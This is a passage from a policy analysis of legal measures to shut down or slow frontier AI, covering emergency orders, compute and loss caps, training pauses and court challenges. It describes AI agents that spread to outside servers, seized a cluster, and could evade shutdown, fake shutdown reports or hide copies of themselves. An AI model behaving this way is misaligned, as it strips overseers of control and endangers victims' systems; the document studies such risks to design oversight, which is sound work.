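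California would also require companies to prepare verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. Such plans matter because no law guarantees that developers can shut down a failing system, as Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said in a statement about the federal bill. The governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature on the recommendations from January.

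Congress could still block California's plan. Stan reported in September that the Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in this area. But the three main bills of early December would all leave stronger state laws in place.

### An order hour by hour

Suppose the Kill Switch Act is in force, and a developer discovers through monitoring that several thousand of its agents are active on outside servers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would do most of the government's work. The times below are invented, except for the two deadlines in the row on reconsideration.

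| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Hours 0–4 | Evidence | The developer sends CISA its logs, the model's version and the addresses that the agents have reached. CISA compares these with what victims find on their own servers. |
| Hours 4–7 | Decision | The secretary of homeland security consults the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, then chooses the mildest action likely to stop the harm. |
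| Hours 7–8 | Notice | The order names the model, its modified versions, the required action and the deadline. The developer warns its customers. |
| Hours 8–10 | Stopping running copies | Engineers cut the agents' network access, save a record of what they were doing, cancel their passwords and keys, and stop the processes. |
| Hours 10–24 | Securing the weights | The developer lists every copy, limits access to a few named people and keeps the weights as evidence. |
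| Days 2–3 | Checking compliance | Inspectors compare the developer's confirmation with job records, power use and network traffic. |
| By day 7 after the order | Reconsideration | The developer has 48 hours to ask for a review, and the secretary has five days to answer. Silence counts as a refusal, and the order stays in force throughout. |
| Later | Restoring service | The developer reopens the model to a few customers under close monitoring, then to the rest. |

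The timetable assumes that the developer calls CISA at once, but the bill gives developers 15 days to report a covered incident. OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents on 19 July and could have waited until 3 August to report it. Even if Hugging Face had called earlier, CISA would not have known which company to send an order to. An emergency power needs a much shorter reporting deadline, perhaps a few hours after a developer has good reason to think its agents are active on someone else's systems.

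Engineers should cut the network connection before they stop the agents. Otherwise, agents that are still running might detect that others have stopped and copy files elsewhere. Stopping the agents first could also destroy evidence, because part of their work exists only in the computer's temporary memory. The software that manages large clusters usually restarts any process that fails, so engineers also have to switch that feature off.

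The stop command must not depend on any system that the agents might control. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a cluster. An agent with that control could cancel a shutdown command or fake the report that the shutdown had worked. Engineers can avoid this by using a separate system to switch off power or network equipment, but this also takes other work offline.

Stopping the model does not clean up the computers it has broken into. Ordinary malicious programs the agents left behind would keep running, and stolen passwords would keep working. Victims would need a list of affected addresses within hours. The bill requires the developer to notify the model's users and operators but does not mention the people whose systems the model attacked.

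Inspectors have the hardest job if a model has set up a hidden copy of itself inside the company, as Cotra expects frontier agents will soon be able to do. The copy would not appear on the developer's list, but an inspector could measure how many chips were busy and ask the company to account for each one. If a data centre had 10,000 chips running and the job records explained 9,700, inspectors would need to physically check the other 300.

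The bill does not set a test for restoring service. A cautious official could leave an order in place for months to avoid being responsible for a second incident. The July version of the FRONTIER Act handles this better, because each order must state how the developer can remove the risk and what would end the order.

### Where the copies are

A shutdown is easiest when a single developer holds all the copies of a closed model on one cloud. The developer's engineers can find the running copies in their own records and stop them within hours. They also have to look for copies outside the public service, since staff may be running the model in research clusters, training experiments and automated coding tools.

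Many commercial models run on several companies' systems. Anthropic, for example, also sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each company has its own engineers and procedure for stopping a service, so a full shutdown takes as long as the slowest company needs. Under the Kill Switch Act, a cloud company that earned enough from the model could receive its own order, while a smaller host might be exempt. The developer's contracts should therefore require every host to obey a stop notice at any hour, and the hosts should practise the shutdown together.

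Once a model's weights are public, an order can only reduce the number of copies in use. A government could tell repositories to remove the files and large cloud companies to stop hosting the model, which would cut off people who depend on those services. Anyone who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them in private and share them again. If even 1 percent of 20,000 downloaders ignored the order, 200 independent copies would remain. A government that believes a model is too dangerous to leave any copies in use has to act before the developer publishes the weights.

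If a model has been stolen, officials may not know whom to order to shut it down or where the servers are, and they cannot expect the thief to confirm that a shutdown is complete. The amount of hardware the thief needs is of limited help in finding the model. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, so that its weights fill a terabyte. Two large AI servers could then hold one working copy. If each copy could serve 50 agents at once, a group of 1,200 agents, the number that used the message board in July, would need 24 copies, or 48 servers. A criminal could rent that many under false names. Cloud companies could look for unexplained customers with this pattern of use, and police could seize the servers once they found them, but neither would work within hours.

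The Kill Switch Act treats a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control. That is a sensible trigger because a shutdown order still works at that point. Once a copy is outside the developer's facilities, the government has to find it before it can be shut down.

### Hospitals and companies that depend on the model

The June suspension cut off users who had nothing to do with the security concern. Losing a model for a day would only annoy a hospital that uses it to draft letters, but could delay urgent cases if the hospital uses it to decide which scans a doctor should read first. Some customers will be using the model for security work, and an order could leave them without it during the attack that prompted the order.

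The Kill Switch Act addresses some of this by requiring CISA, when it writes the rules on shutdown systems, to consider both the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure and the use of graduated measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. If the danger came from agents that could use the internet, an order might block that access without affecting the hospital's letters. An exception for hospitals would be harder to defend if the model itself were trying to escape, because every remaining copy would give it another chance to escape.

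An earlier version of a model is a useful substitute only if it does not have the same fault. Models from the same developer are often trained in similar ways, so the government would need to know whether the earlier version shares the fault before ordering a shutdown. Customers could switch to a rival instead, but the rival might not have enough computing power to serve them all at once. Bureau of AI advises companies to record how they would disable each important system and what would then stop working, and to practise disabling it. A hospital could prepare in the same way for a government order that shuts down a model it uses.

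An official with weak evidence can justify a short suspension much more easily than a long one, because a short one costs less. Suppose that suspending a model costs its users and developer $200 million a day and would halve the risk of the $500 billion botnet. A week-long order would cost $1.4 billion and be worthwhile if the probability of the botnet were above about 0.6 percent. A 90-day order would cost $18 billion, and the probability would have to exceed 7.2 percent. The case for a short order is stronger still if engineers can use the week to find out whether the danger is real.

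### Emergency powers without an emergency

Frazier objects that emergency powers could become normal before any emergency exists. The objection has some historical support, because such powers have outlasted their purpose or been extended beyond it. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and every president since has renewed it. IEEPA had been in force for almost half a century before a president used it to impose tariffs. An AI emergency could also be hard to end, since a year without incidents would not prove that the danger had passed.

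The objection applies most strongly to powers that rest on a forecast. Under the Kill Switch Act, an official must point to something that has happened, although the wide definition of a covered incident weakens this protection. The FRONTIER Act would let an official act on an impending danger. This makes it useful against a risk that nobody has yet demonstrated, but also easier to misuse, for example against a company that has annoyed the government.

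Supporters of this power propose limits on how officials can use it. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the commerce secretary would have to justify an order at an expedited hearing, the developer could then go to court, and Congress would receive every order and a twice-yearly report. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would confine emergency action to imminent threats that the ordinary safety standards do not yet cover, with prompt review by a court.

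Some of these limits are weaker than they look. A final order under the July bill would last up to 90 days, but the secretary could renew it by making a new finding, and renewal could become routine, as it has for national emergencies. No court could suspend the provisional order that comes first, so a developer might be under it for 45 days before a judge considered the evidence. The Kill Switch Act has no time limit, but it would let the developer go to the appeals court immediately.

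The FRONTIER Act would also make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could then no longer choose an older law with fewer safeguards, although they might still use export controls by giving a different reason. But a narrow law could leave the government with less power than it has now. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October set its threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and would in effect have made the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today.

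Officials acted before an emergency in June without a new power, so refusing to create one would not prevent them from doing so again. A narrow law with a short time limit would probably restrain them more than the current mix of older laws does. Congress could, for instance, limit the first order to 72 hours unless a judge extended it after seeing the evidence in private. At $200 million a day, a mistaken order that ended after 72 hours would cost $600 million, compared with $9 billion for one that ran for 45 days.

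## Halting or slowing development by law

Unlike an emergency order, a moratorium also stops work on models that nobody has built yet. The government does not have to find a fault in each model, but a moratorium also delays developers whose models would have been harmless. A legal speed limit is milder because it lets models keep improving but makes developers take longer between one model and the next.

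In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for six months and use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter called for a government moratorium if developers did not pause quickly, but no government imposed one. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched the AI company xAI that July. The letter gave no way to tell, before training a model, whether it would be more powerful than GPT-4. A law would need a way to do this, so legislators must first define which training it would halt.

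### What a halt can cover

| What the law halts | What it bans | How officials find a breach | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI training | Training a model of any size | Inspections, which can find a large data centre but not a laptop | Use of existing models; small-scale training in private |
| Training above a compute threshold | Any training that uses more than a stated number of operations | Chip sales, electricity use, cloud companies' records, inspections | More efficient training below the limit; better tools for finished models |
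| Systems with listed abilities | Building or running a model that can, for example, copy itself to outside computers | Tests during and after training | Abilities that testers miss or a model hides |
| AI-run AI research | Using AI beyond a stated amount to make more capable AI | The developer's records of which model did which job; embedded evaluators | Research by people with some AI help; research by models too small for the law to cover |

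A ban on all training would cover many models that don't pose the risk. Hospitals train small models to read scans and banks train them to spot fraud, some of them on a desktop computer. A ban on listed abilities would be much more precise, but testers can't find an ability until a model has it, and by then the model's weights exist and could be stolen. Limits on computing power avoid this problem because they take effect before training starts.

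### How long a banned training run takes

The amount of computation used in training is the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds. At 40 percent of its theoretical maximum, Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that rate, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and take 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. With 100,000 chips, the same training takes about 29 days.

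If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the larger cluster needs 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company. The smaller cluster needs 14 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre. Inspectors who find the chips must also establish what they are being used for, because the same chips can train a new model or serve customers with an old one. For that, inspectors need the operator's job records and some way to check that the records are true.

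The law must also count all the computation used to train a model. A developer could train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, stop, and later continue from the same weights with another 6 × 10²⁵. Each run would be under a limit of 10²⁶, but the total would exceed it. The count has to include reinforcement learning, or developers will shift more of their computation to it.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, describe what governments would need to impose one. Governments would have to know where advanced chips are, control the factories that make them and monitor what the chips do. They would also need other sources of information, such as whistleblowers, and ways to stop model weights and research secrets from spreading. Much of this takes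 a long time to set up, so a government that might want a halt in 2027 would have to start tracking chips well before it decided whether to impose one. Tracking is a small enough burden to justify on weak evidence.

### More efficient training

A fixed cap on computing power weakens as developers learn to get the same performance from less of it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how long it takes for the computing power needed for a given performance to halve, which range from six to eight months.

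If the computation needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight months, then two years from now 10²⁶ operations will produce a model that would take 8 × 10²⁶ today. If it halves every six months, the same model would take 1.6 × 10²⁷ today. To keep its original effect, the cap of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in the first case and 6 × 10²⁴ in the second. The lower caps would also be harder to enforce, because 10,000 chips could exceed them in 36 or 18 days instead of 290.

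A cap would slow progress considerably even if nobody lowered it. Developers have been increasing the computing power behind frontier language models about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. That is about 2.3 doublings a year, and efficiency gains with an eight-month halving time add another 1.5. Under a cap at the present level, only the efficiency gains would continue, so effective computing power would double 1.5 times a year instead of 3.8, or roughly 40 percent of the old rate. The true figure might be lower, since researchers also need computing power to discover better methods.

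A law that restricted research into new training methods but let companies keep improving their data might miss the larger source of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of SB 53's threshold, so the finding may not hold for frontier models.

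### OpenAI's pretraining record

The rate of improvement can also change suddenly. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI reports this loss as log-perplexity. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a model that scores 0.99 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 37 percent, and one that scores 0.76 gives it about 47 percent.

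GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the 13 models in the record. Until February 2026 pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI would have taken 2.7 years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate, but would take less than five months at the new one.

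The new rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research and a large stock of unused computing power at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of the measurement, which uses a small amount of OpenAI's own code.

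The sevenfold figure does not mean that a compute cap now erodes seven times as fast, because a lower loss can come from more computing power as well as better methods. But it makes a fixed timetable for lowering the cap look risky. Suppose the computing power needed for a given performance began to halve every three months instead of every eight. After a year, a cap would allow models equivalent to those that needed 16 times the capped computing power when it was set, while the legislature would have planned for less than three times. A regulator that could revise the cap every few months, using developers' confidential data, would cope better.

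### A cap on pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes how this might work. Each developer would adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. A legislature could turn this promise into law. Such a cap would limit the result of pretraining rather than the computing power used, so more efficient training would not weaken it.

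However, it leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. The July agents had learned some of their habits through reinforcement learning.

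Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on loss, using 19 models with public weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a constant loss, their scores on an index of many benchmarks rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 percent of the progress would have continued under a cap, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. If those companies could improve only reinforcement learning, they would presumably spend far more on it, and more progress would continue despite the cap.

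A developer could also cheat by making a capable model's loss look high. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be very capable, but its loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to every Z in the test text. A regulator could catch crude tricks by testing the model before and after a little extra training.

It is also unknown what loss would be safe. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A limit at 0.70 would rest on a guess about what models can do at that loss. A loss limit might still be better than a compute cap as one measure among several, because it tracks what the computing power achieved.

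### Speed limits and the 14-day wait

A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would make a developer wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successor. Amodei made it the fourth of his five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The fifth would add capability thresholds, blocking the training or deployment of models without matching gains in safety and security, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

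Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), though Amodei says it may get longer. It begins when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Safety and security staff can use the model immediately, two weeks before the colleagues who are building its successor. Parekh notes that Amodei describes the wait as an experiment, not a permanent commitment.

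The effect of a 14-day wait depends on the length of the development cycle. gw estimates that two recent OpenAI models were five to six months apart, so the table assumes a 150-day cycle. It shows how long the cycle would become if all work on the next model stopped during the wait.

| Normal cycle | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 days | 164 days (9% longer) | 210 days (40% longer) | 240 days (60% longer) |
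| 60 days | 74 days (23% longer) | 120 days (100% longer) | 150 days (150% longer) |
| 20 days | 34 days (70% longer) | 80 days (300% longer) | 110 days (450% longer) |

Researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait. If the new model makes research s times as fast, a wait of w days delays research by w × (1 − 1/s) days. When s is 1.2, a 14-day wait causes a delay of 2.3 days, which is under 2 percent of a 150-day cycle. The delay is seven days when s is 2 and nearly 13 when s is 10. Anthropic's wait would therefore barely slow development at present speeds. It would slow development much more if each model greatly accelerated work on the next and cycles shrank to a few weeks, which is the runaway process Amodei wants to prevent. A 90-day wait would then allow no more than about four generations a year, however fast the research became.

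A wait is also hard to enforce. A developer could release many small improvements and argue that none was significant. It could present capability research as safety work, since a method that makes a model more reliable often also makes it more useful. Embedded evaluators could check which model had worked on which experiment, but they would have to judge each experiment's purpose.

### California's plans and OpenAI's limits

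California officials recommended in November that the state have the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, according to the governor. They also want companies to be open about how much of their research is done by AI.

According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a bill introduced in December would impose a waiting period from April 2027 and limit the share of a developer's computing power that could go to frontier research, including training. The bill leaves the length of the waiting period and the limit on computing power blank for now. It would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations.

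A limit on research computing would have an immediate effect. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and the law lets it use 20 percent of them for research. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 145 days instead of 29, even if the developer ran no other experiments. But the limit is a share, so buying more chips raises it. With 250,000 chips, the developer could use 50,000 for research and finish the same run in 58 days.

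Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. They think that, quite optimistically, it could gain about a year, but they find serious gaps in it. The bill exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations, and training has become so efficient that a new model below that line could be better at research than the older, larger models developers could use after a wait of several months. A developer could also let a start-up do the research and then use the results. Independent checks of how developers use their computing power would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the limit took effect.

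In OpenAI's essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman argue that companies must keep building smarter AI, but with limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. In a statement that Landymore quotes, Altman wrote that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows and as people become more capable.

A ceiling that rises with evidence avoids the main fault of a fixed date, which arrives whether or not anyone has made the models safer. But it is hard to measure. Models already far exceed people at some tasks and lag behind them at others, so "relative to people" has no clear meaning until someone chooses the tasks. Loss could serve as a numerical measure, but it compares models with one another, not with people. Someone must also decide when confidence has grown enough to raise the ceiling, and a developer waiting to train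 its next model is badly placed to do so.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with any of a list of "precursor" traits.

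The list is meant to let officials act before superintelligence exists. A ban that applied only to finished superintelligence would be useless if no one could enforce it against such a capable system. But Reason, a libertarian magazine, complained in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the listed traits already describe existing systems.

A ban on every model that could help design its successor or get around its developer's controls would cover models that companies now run, and any other list of early signs is open to the same complaint in 2026. Supporters could answer that the law is meant to cover some current models, since the July attack showed that they can be dangerous. That would be a fair answer if Congress had decided to shut those models down, but a poor one if a company could break the law by continuing to sell a coding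 tool that had caused no trouble.

Drafters could reduce the problem by setting a measurable threshold for each trait. For example, the law might cover a model only if it kept itself running on outside computers for 24 hours in at least one in ten tests. Drafters could also exempt models that were on the market before a certain date, though this would not address any danger from those models. Both changes would make the list easier to comply with, but also to evade.

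According to Gioino, the bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, but Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when the new Congress meets with Democrats in control of both chambers. Reason reports that Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority. Such a ban would not affect most current uses of AI, but legislators would have to specify how much AI help turns ordinary research into recursive self-improvement.

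### Asilomar

Biologists halted some of their own work in the 1970s. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a laboratory might create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. Nobody had shown that this would happen. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and putting DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, into bacteria.

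Researchers appear to have complied with the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of it with rules that matched precautions to risk. Low-risk work needed ordinary laboratory care. Riskier work needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and the most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued binding guidelines for the researchers it funded. It relaxed them over the following years, as the danger came to look smaller than people had feared.

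The moratorium worked partly because it was narrow. Scientists knew which experiments they had to postpone, and they could do other useful work in the meantime. They also knew that a conference would soon decide what came next. An AI moratorium could likewise halt only training runs above a certain size and set a date for a review.

The field was also small and mostly publicly funded, though, and no company yet depended on selling the results. Compliance weakened once there were commercial rewards to compete for. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. AI developers already compete for commercial rewards, with far more money at stake, so a voluntary halt is much less likely to hold for them.

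### The gain-of-function pause

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or help them spread more easily through the air between mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects at first, but the NIH later exempted roughly half, including work that seemed useful for preparing for MERS.

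In December 2017, the US government ended the three-year pause and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. Few projects ever went through the review. The pause had not settled the disagreement behind it, and scientists continued to argue about which experiments the review covered. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another pause on dangerous gain-of-function research.

The government could easily enforce this pause by withholding grants, but the pause did not bind private or foreign laboratories. Frontier AI developers pay for their own research, so a similar funding pause would hardly affect them, and Congress would need to pass a law. The exemptions are a more useful precedent. The pause's broad definition at first covered harmless projects, which officials could exempt case by case without ending the whole pause. An AI law could let a regulator do the same for, say, a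 model designed to predict protein structures, which might exceed a compute threshold without being able to hack anything.

### The case for a halt

The main argument for halting or slowing development by law is that it could give safety researchers more time. If they need two years to make a certain kind of model safe and developers will build it in one, a halt could provide the missing year. It would do so without giving any domestic rival the lead, and officials would not have to recognise the one dangerous model among many. Faster progress has also left less time for safety work.

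Amodei's botnet alone would hardly justify such a drastic measure. Suppose a one-year halt on larger training runs cost $200 billion and removed 80 percent of the risk. If the disaster would cause a loss of $500 billion, the halt would break even at a disaster probability of 200 ÷ (0.8 × 500), or 50 percent. For a loss of $10 trillion, the break-even probability would be 2.5 percent. Supporters of a halt usually have even worse outcomes in mind, such as a permanent loss of control over AI or human extinction. People who think those outcomes are realistic can therefore favour a halt while those who expect only costly cyberattacks prefer monitoring, even if both groups agree about everything that happened in July.

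A halt would delay medicines, scientific results and better defences against hackers. If a more capable model would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, a one-year delay would mean 100,000 deaths. The usual reply is that existing models would stay in use and the benefits would come later instead of disappearing, while some disasters can't be undone. That is true for humanity as a whole, but not for patients who would die before the treatment arrived. The reply is good if the halt is short and the feared disaster is irreversible, but weak if the halt lasts a decade. Companies whose chips stood idle might also seek compensation.

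**Stockpiled hardware.** Developers could buy chips and improve their methods during a halt, then train a much stronger model the day it ended. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the stock available for training grew at the same rate and efficiency kept improving 2.8-fold a year, effective computing power would jump sevenfold after a one-year halt and fiftyfold after two years. If gw is right, something similar happened at OpenAI in 2026, when delayed improvements arrived together and its loss fell sharply.

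Supporters can reply that developers would have had the chips and methods anyway, and that investors would buy fewer chips if nobody could train on them. Both points are reasonable, but neither removes the danger of a sudden jump. It would be better to lift the limit in steps. A limit that doubled every four months would spread a sevenfold increase over nearly a year and leave time to test each generation of models.

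A law might stop careful companies while others continued in secret. Small experiments, which researchers use to discover more efficient methods, would be especially hard to detect. However, an imperfect halt could still gain time. A hidden project with 10,000 chips would take ten times as long to complete the same training run as an open one with 100,000. It would also have to recruit specialists without any of them talking, which rewards for whistleblowers would make harder. Secrecy is a stronger objection to a long halt, because better methods would steadily reduce the number of chips a secret project needed. The objection is also stronger for foreign projects, which a national law cannot reach.

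There is no agreed way to end a halt on development. Researchers cannot prove that a model is aligned, so a halt that lasted until they did might never end. A fixed term avoids this, but it can run out before anything is solved, and a six-month halt achieves little if nobody uses the time. A law could combine the two approaches. The halt would lapse after one year unless the legislature voted to renew it, and it would end sooner for any developer that met published conditions.

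These conditions could concern control, which testers can measure better than alignment. A developer might have to show that outside experts had failed to steal its weights and that its monitoring caught at least 99 percent of planted escape attempts. By the rule of three used for safety tests, the monitoring would have to catch about 300 planted attempts in a row to support the 99 percent claim. It could still miss a method of escape the testers had not thought of, so the developer would need to keep testing after the halt ended.

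## Legal limits on government action

A developer would probably sue if it received a shutdown order or if a law barred it from training its next model. In the United States it could argue that officials had no authority to act, had poor reasons, gave it no fair hearing, took its property or restricted its speech. If a state had acted, the developer could also argue that the state had regulated activity outside its borders.

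The table rates these challenges against three measures:

- a testing duty, under which developers must run stated safety tests before releasing a frontier model and report the results
- a 14-day suspension of one model, which an official orders because of evidence about that model
- a two-year moratorium on training above a compute threshold

Unless otherwise noted, the ratings apply where a legislature has passed a law for the purpose. An asterisk marks a rating based on analogy, because no court appears to have decided a closely similar question.

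| Challenge | Leading cases | Testing duty | 14-day suspension | Two-year moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No authority | *Youngstown* (1952); *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021) | Weak | Weak; strong if officials stretch an older law* | Very weak; very strong if an agency acts without a new law |
| Poor reasons | *State Farm* (1983); *Baltimore Gas* (1983) | Weak | Moderate; depends on the evidence about the model* | Very weak, because courts barely review a legislature's reasons |
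| No fair hearing | *North American Cold Storage* (1908); *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) | Weak | Weak in a real emergency with a prompt hearing afterwards; otherwise strong | Very weak, because the rule is general |
| Taking of property | *Penn Central* (1978); *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) | Weak, unless the government reveals trade secrets | Weak | Moderate* |
| Restriction of speech | *Corley* (2001); *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) | Weak for test results; moderate for opinions about risk* | Weak, unless officials are punishing the company's opinions* | Weak to moderate* |
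| State overreach (state laws only) | *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) | Weak | Weak inside the state* | Moderate* |

### Authority to act

In 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, because a strike threatened supplies for the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion set out what has become the usual test of presidential power. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress has decided.

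A president who shut down a model without relying on any statute would have an uncertain legal case at best. The case would be even weaker if Congress had passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which makes its own procedure the only one available for an imminent catastrophic risk.

Officials usually cite a statute, and judges then decide whether it authorises the action. Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect clear authorisation from Congress before they accept that an agency has a power of vast economic and political importance. In 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned evictions in most of the country during the pandemic, relying on a 1944 public health law that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. The Supreme Court let evictions resume in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS*. An agency that used an old law on exports or defence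 production to impose a two-year AI moratorium would risk the same result. Its chances might be better if it could present the halt as a matter of national security, because Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that the doctrine should not apply in that area.

*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) also makes vague laws riskier for regulators. Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but now they decide for themselves what it means, so they would give less weight to a regulator's view of what counts as "loss of control". Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to set a compute threshold and revise it as training becomes more efficient. Judges would then check only that the agency had stayed within its limits and reasoned properly.

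### Forecasts as evidence

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious". An agency has to consider the obvious alternatives and give reasons that fit the evidence, as the Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In that case, the government had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, after deciding that the belts would do little good. It lost because it had not considered requiring airbags alone.

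An agency can meet this test with a forecast. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*, decided the same month, nuclear regulators had told licensing boards to assume that permanently stored waste would leak nothing, although nobody could be sure. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption because the regulators had been open about the uncertainty. It added that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The leaded petrol decision had already accepted trends and projections as grounds for restricting a product.

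A judged risk can therefore support a suspension, but the official must justify it first. To suspend the model that went beyond its task in three of 200 test runs, for example, an official would have to admit that the tests did not show whether it could spread across outside computers, explain why the danger was still serious, and say why blocking its internet access would not be enough. A hurried order would most likely fail on the last point.

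The Act does not cover laws that Congress passes. A moratorium is the harshest of the three measures, but if Congress enacted it by statute, courts would review the reasons for it less strictly than those for the other two. They would require only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, unless the moratorium interfered with a right such as free speech.

### Acting first and hearing later

The Constitution's due process clauses normally entitle a company to be heard before the government takes something important from it, but there is a long-standing exception for emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city health inspectors had decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a cold store had gone bad, and demanded that the company hand them over to be destroyed. The Supreme Court held that the city did not need to hold a hearing first. The owner could sue afterwards and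 collect damages if the poultry had been sound.

Under the general test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much that risk would fall with more procedure, and the government's interest in acting without that procedure.

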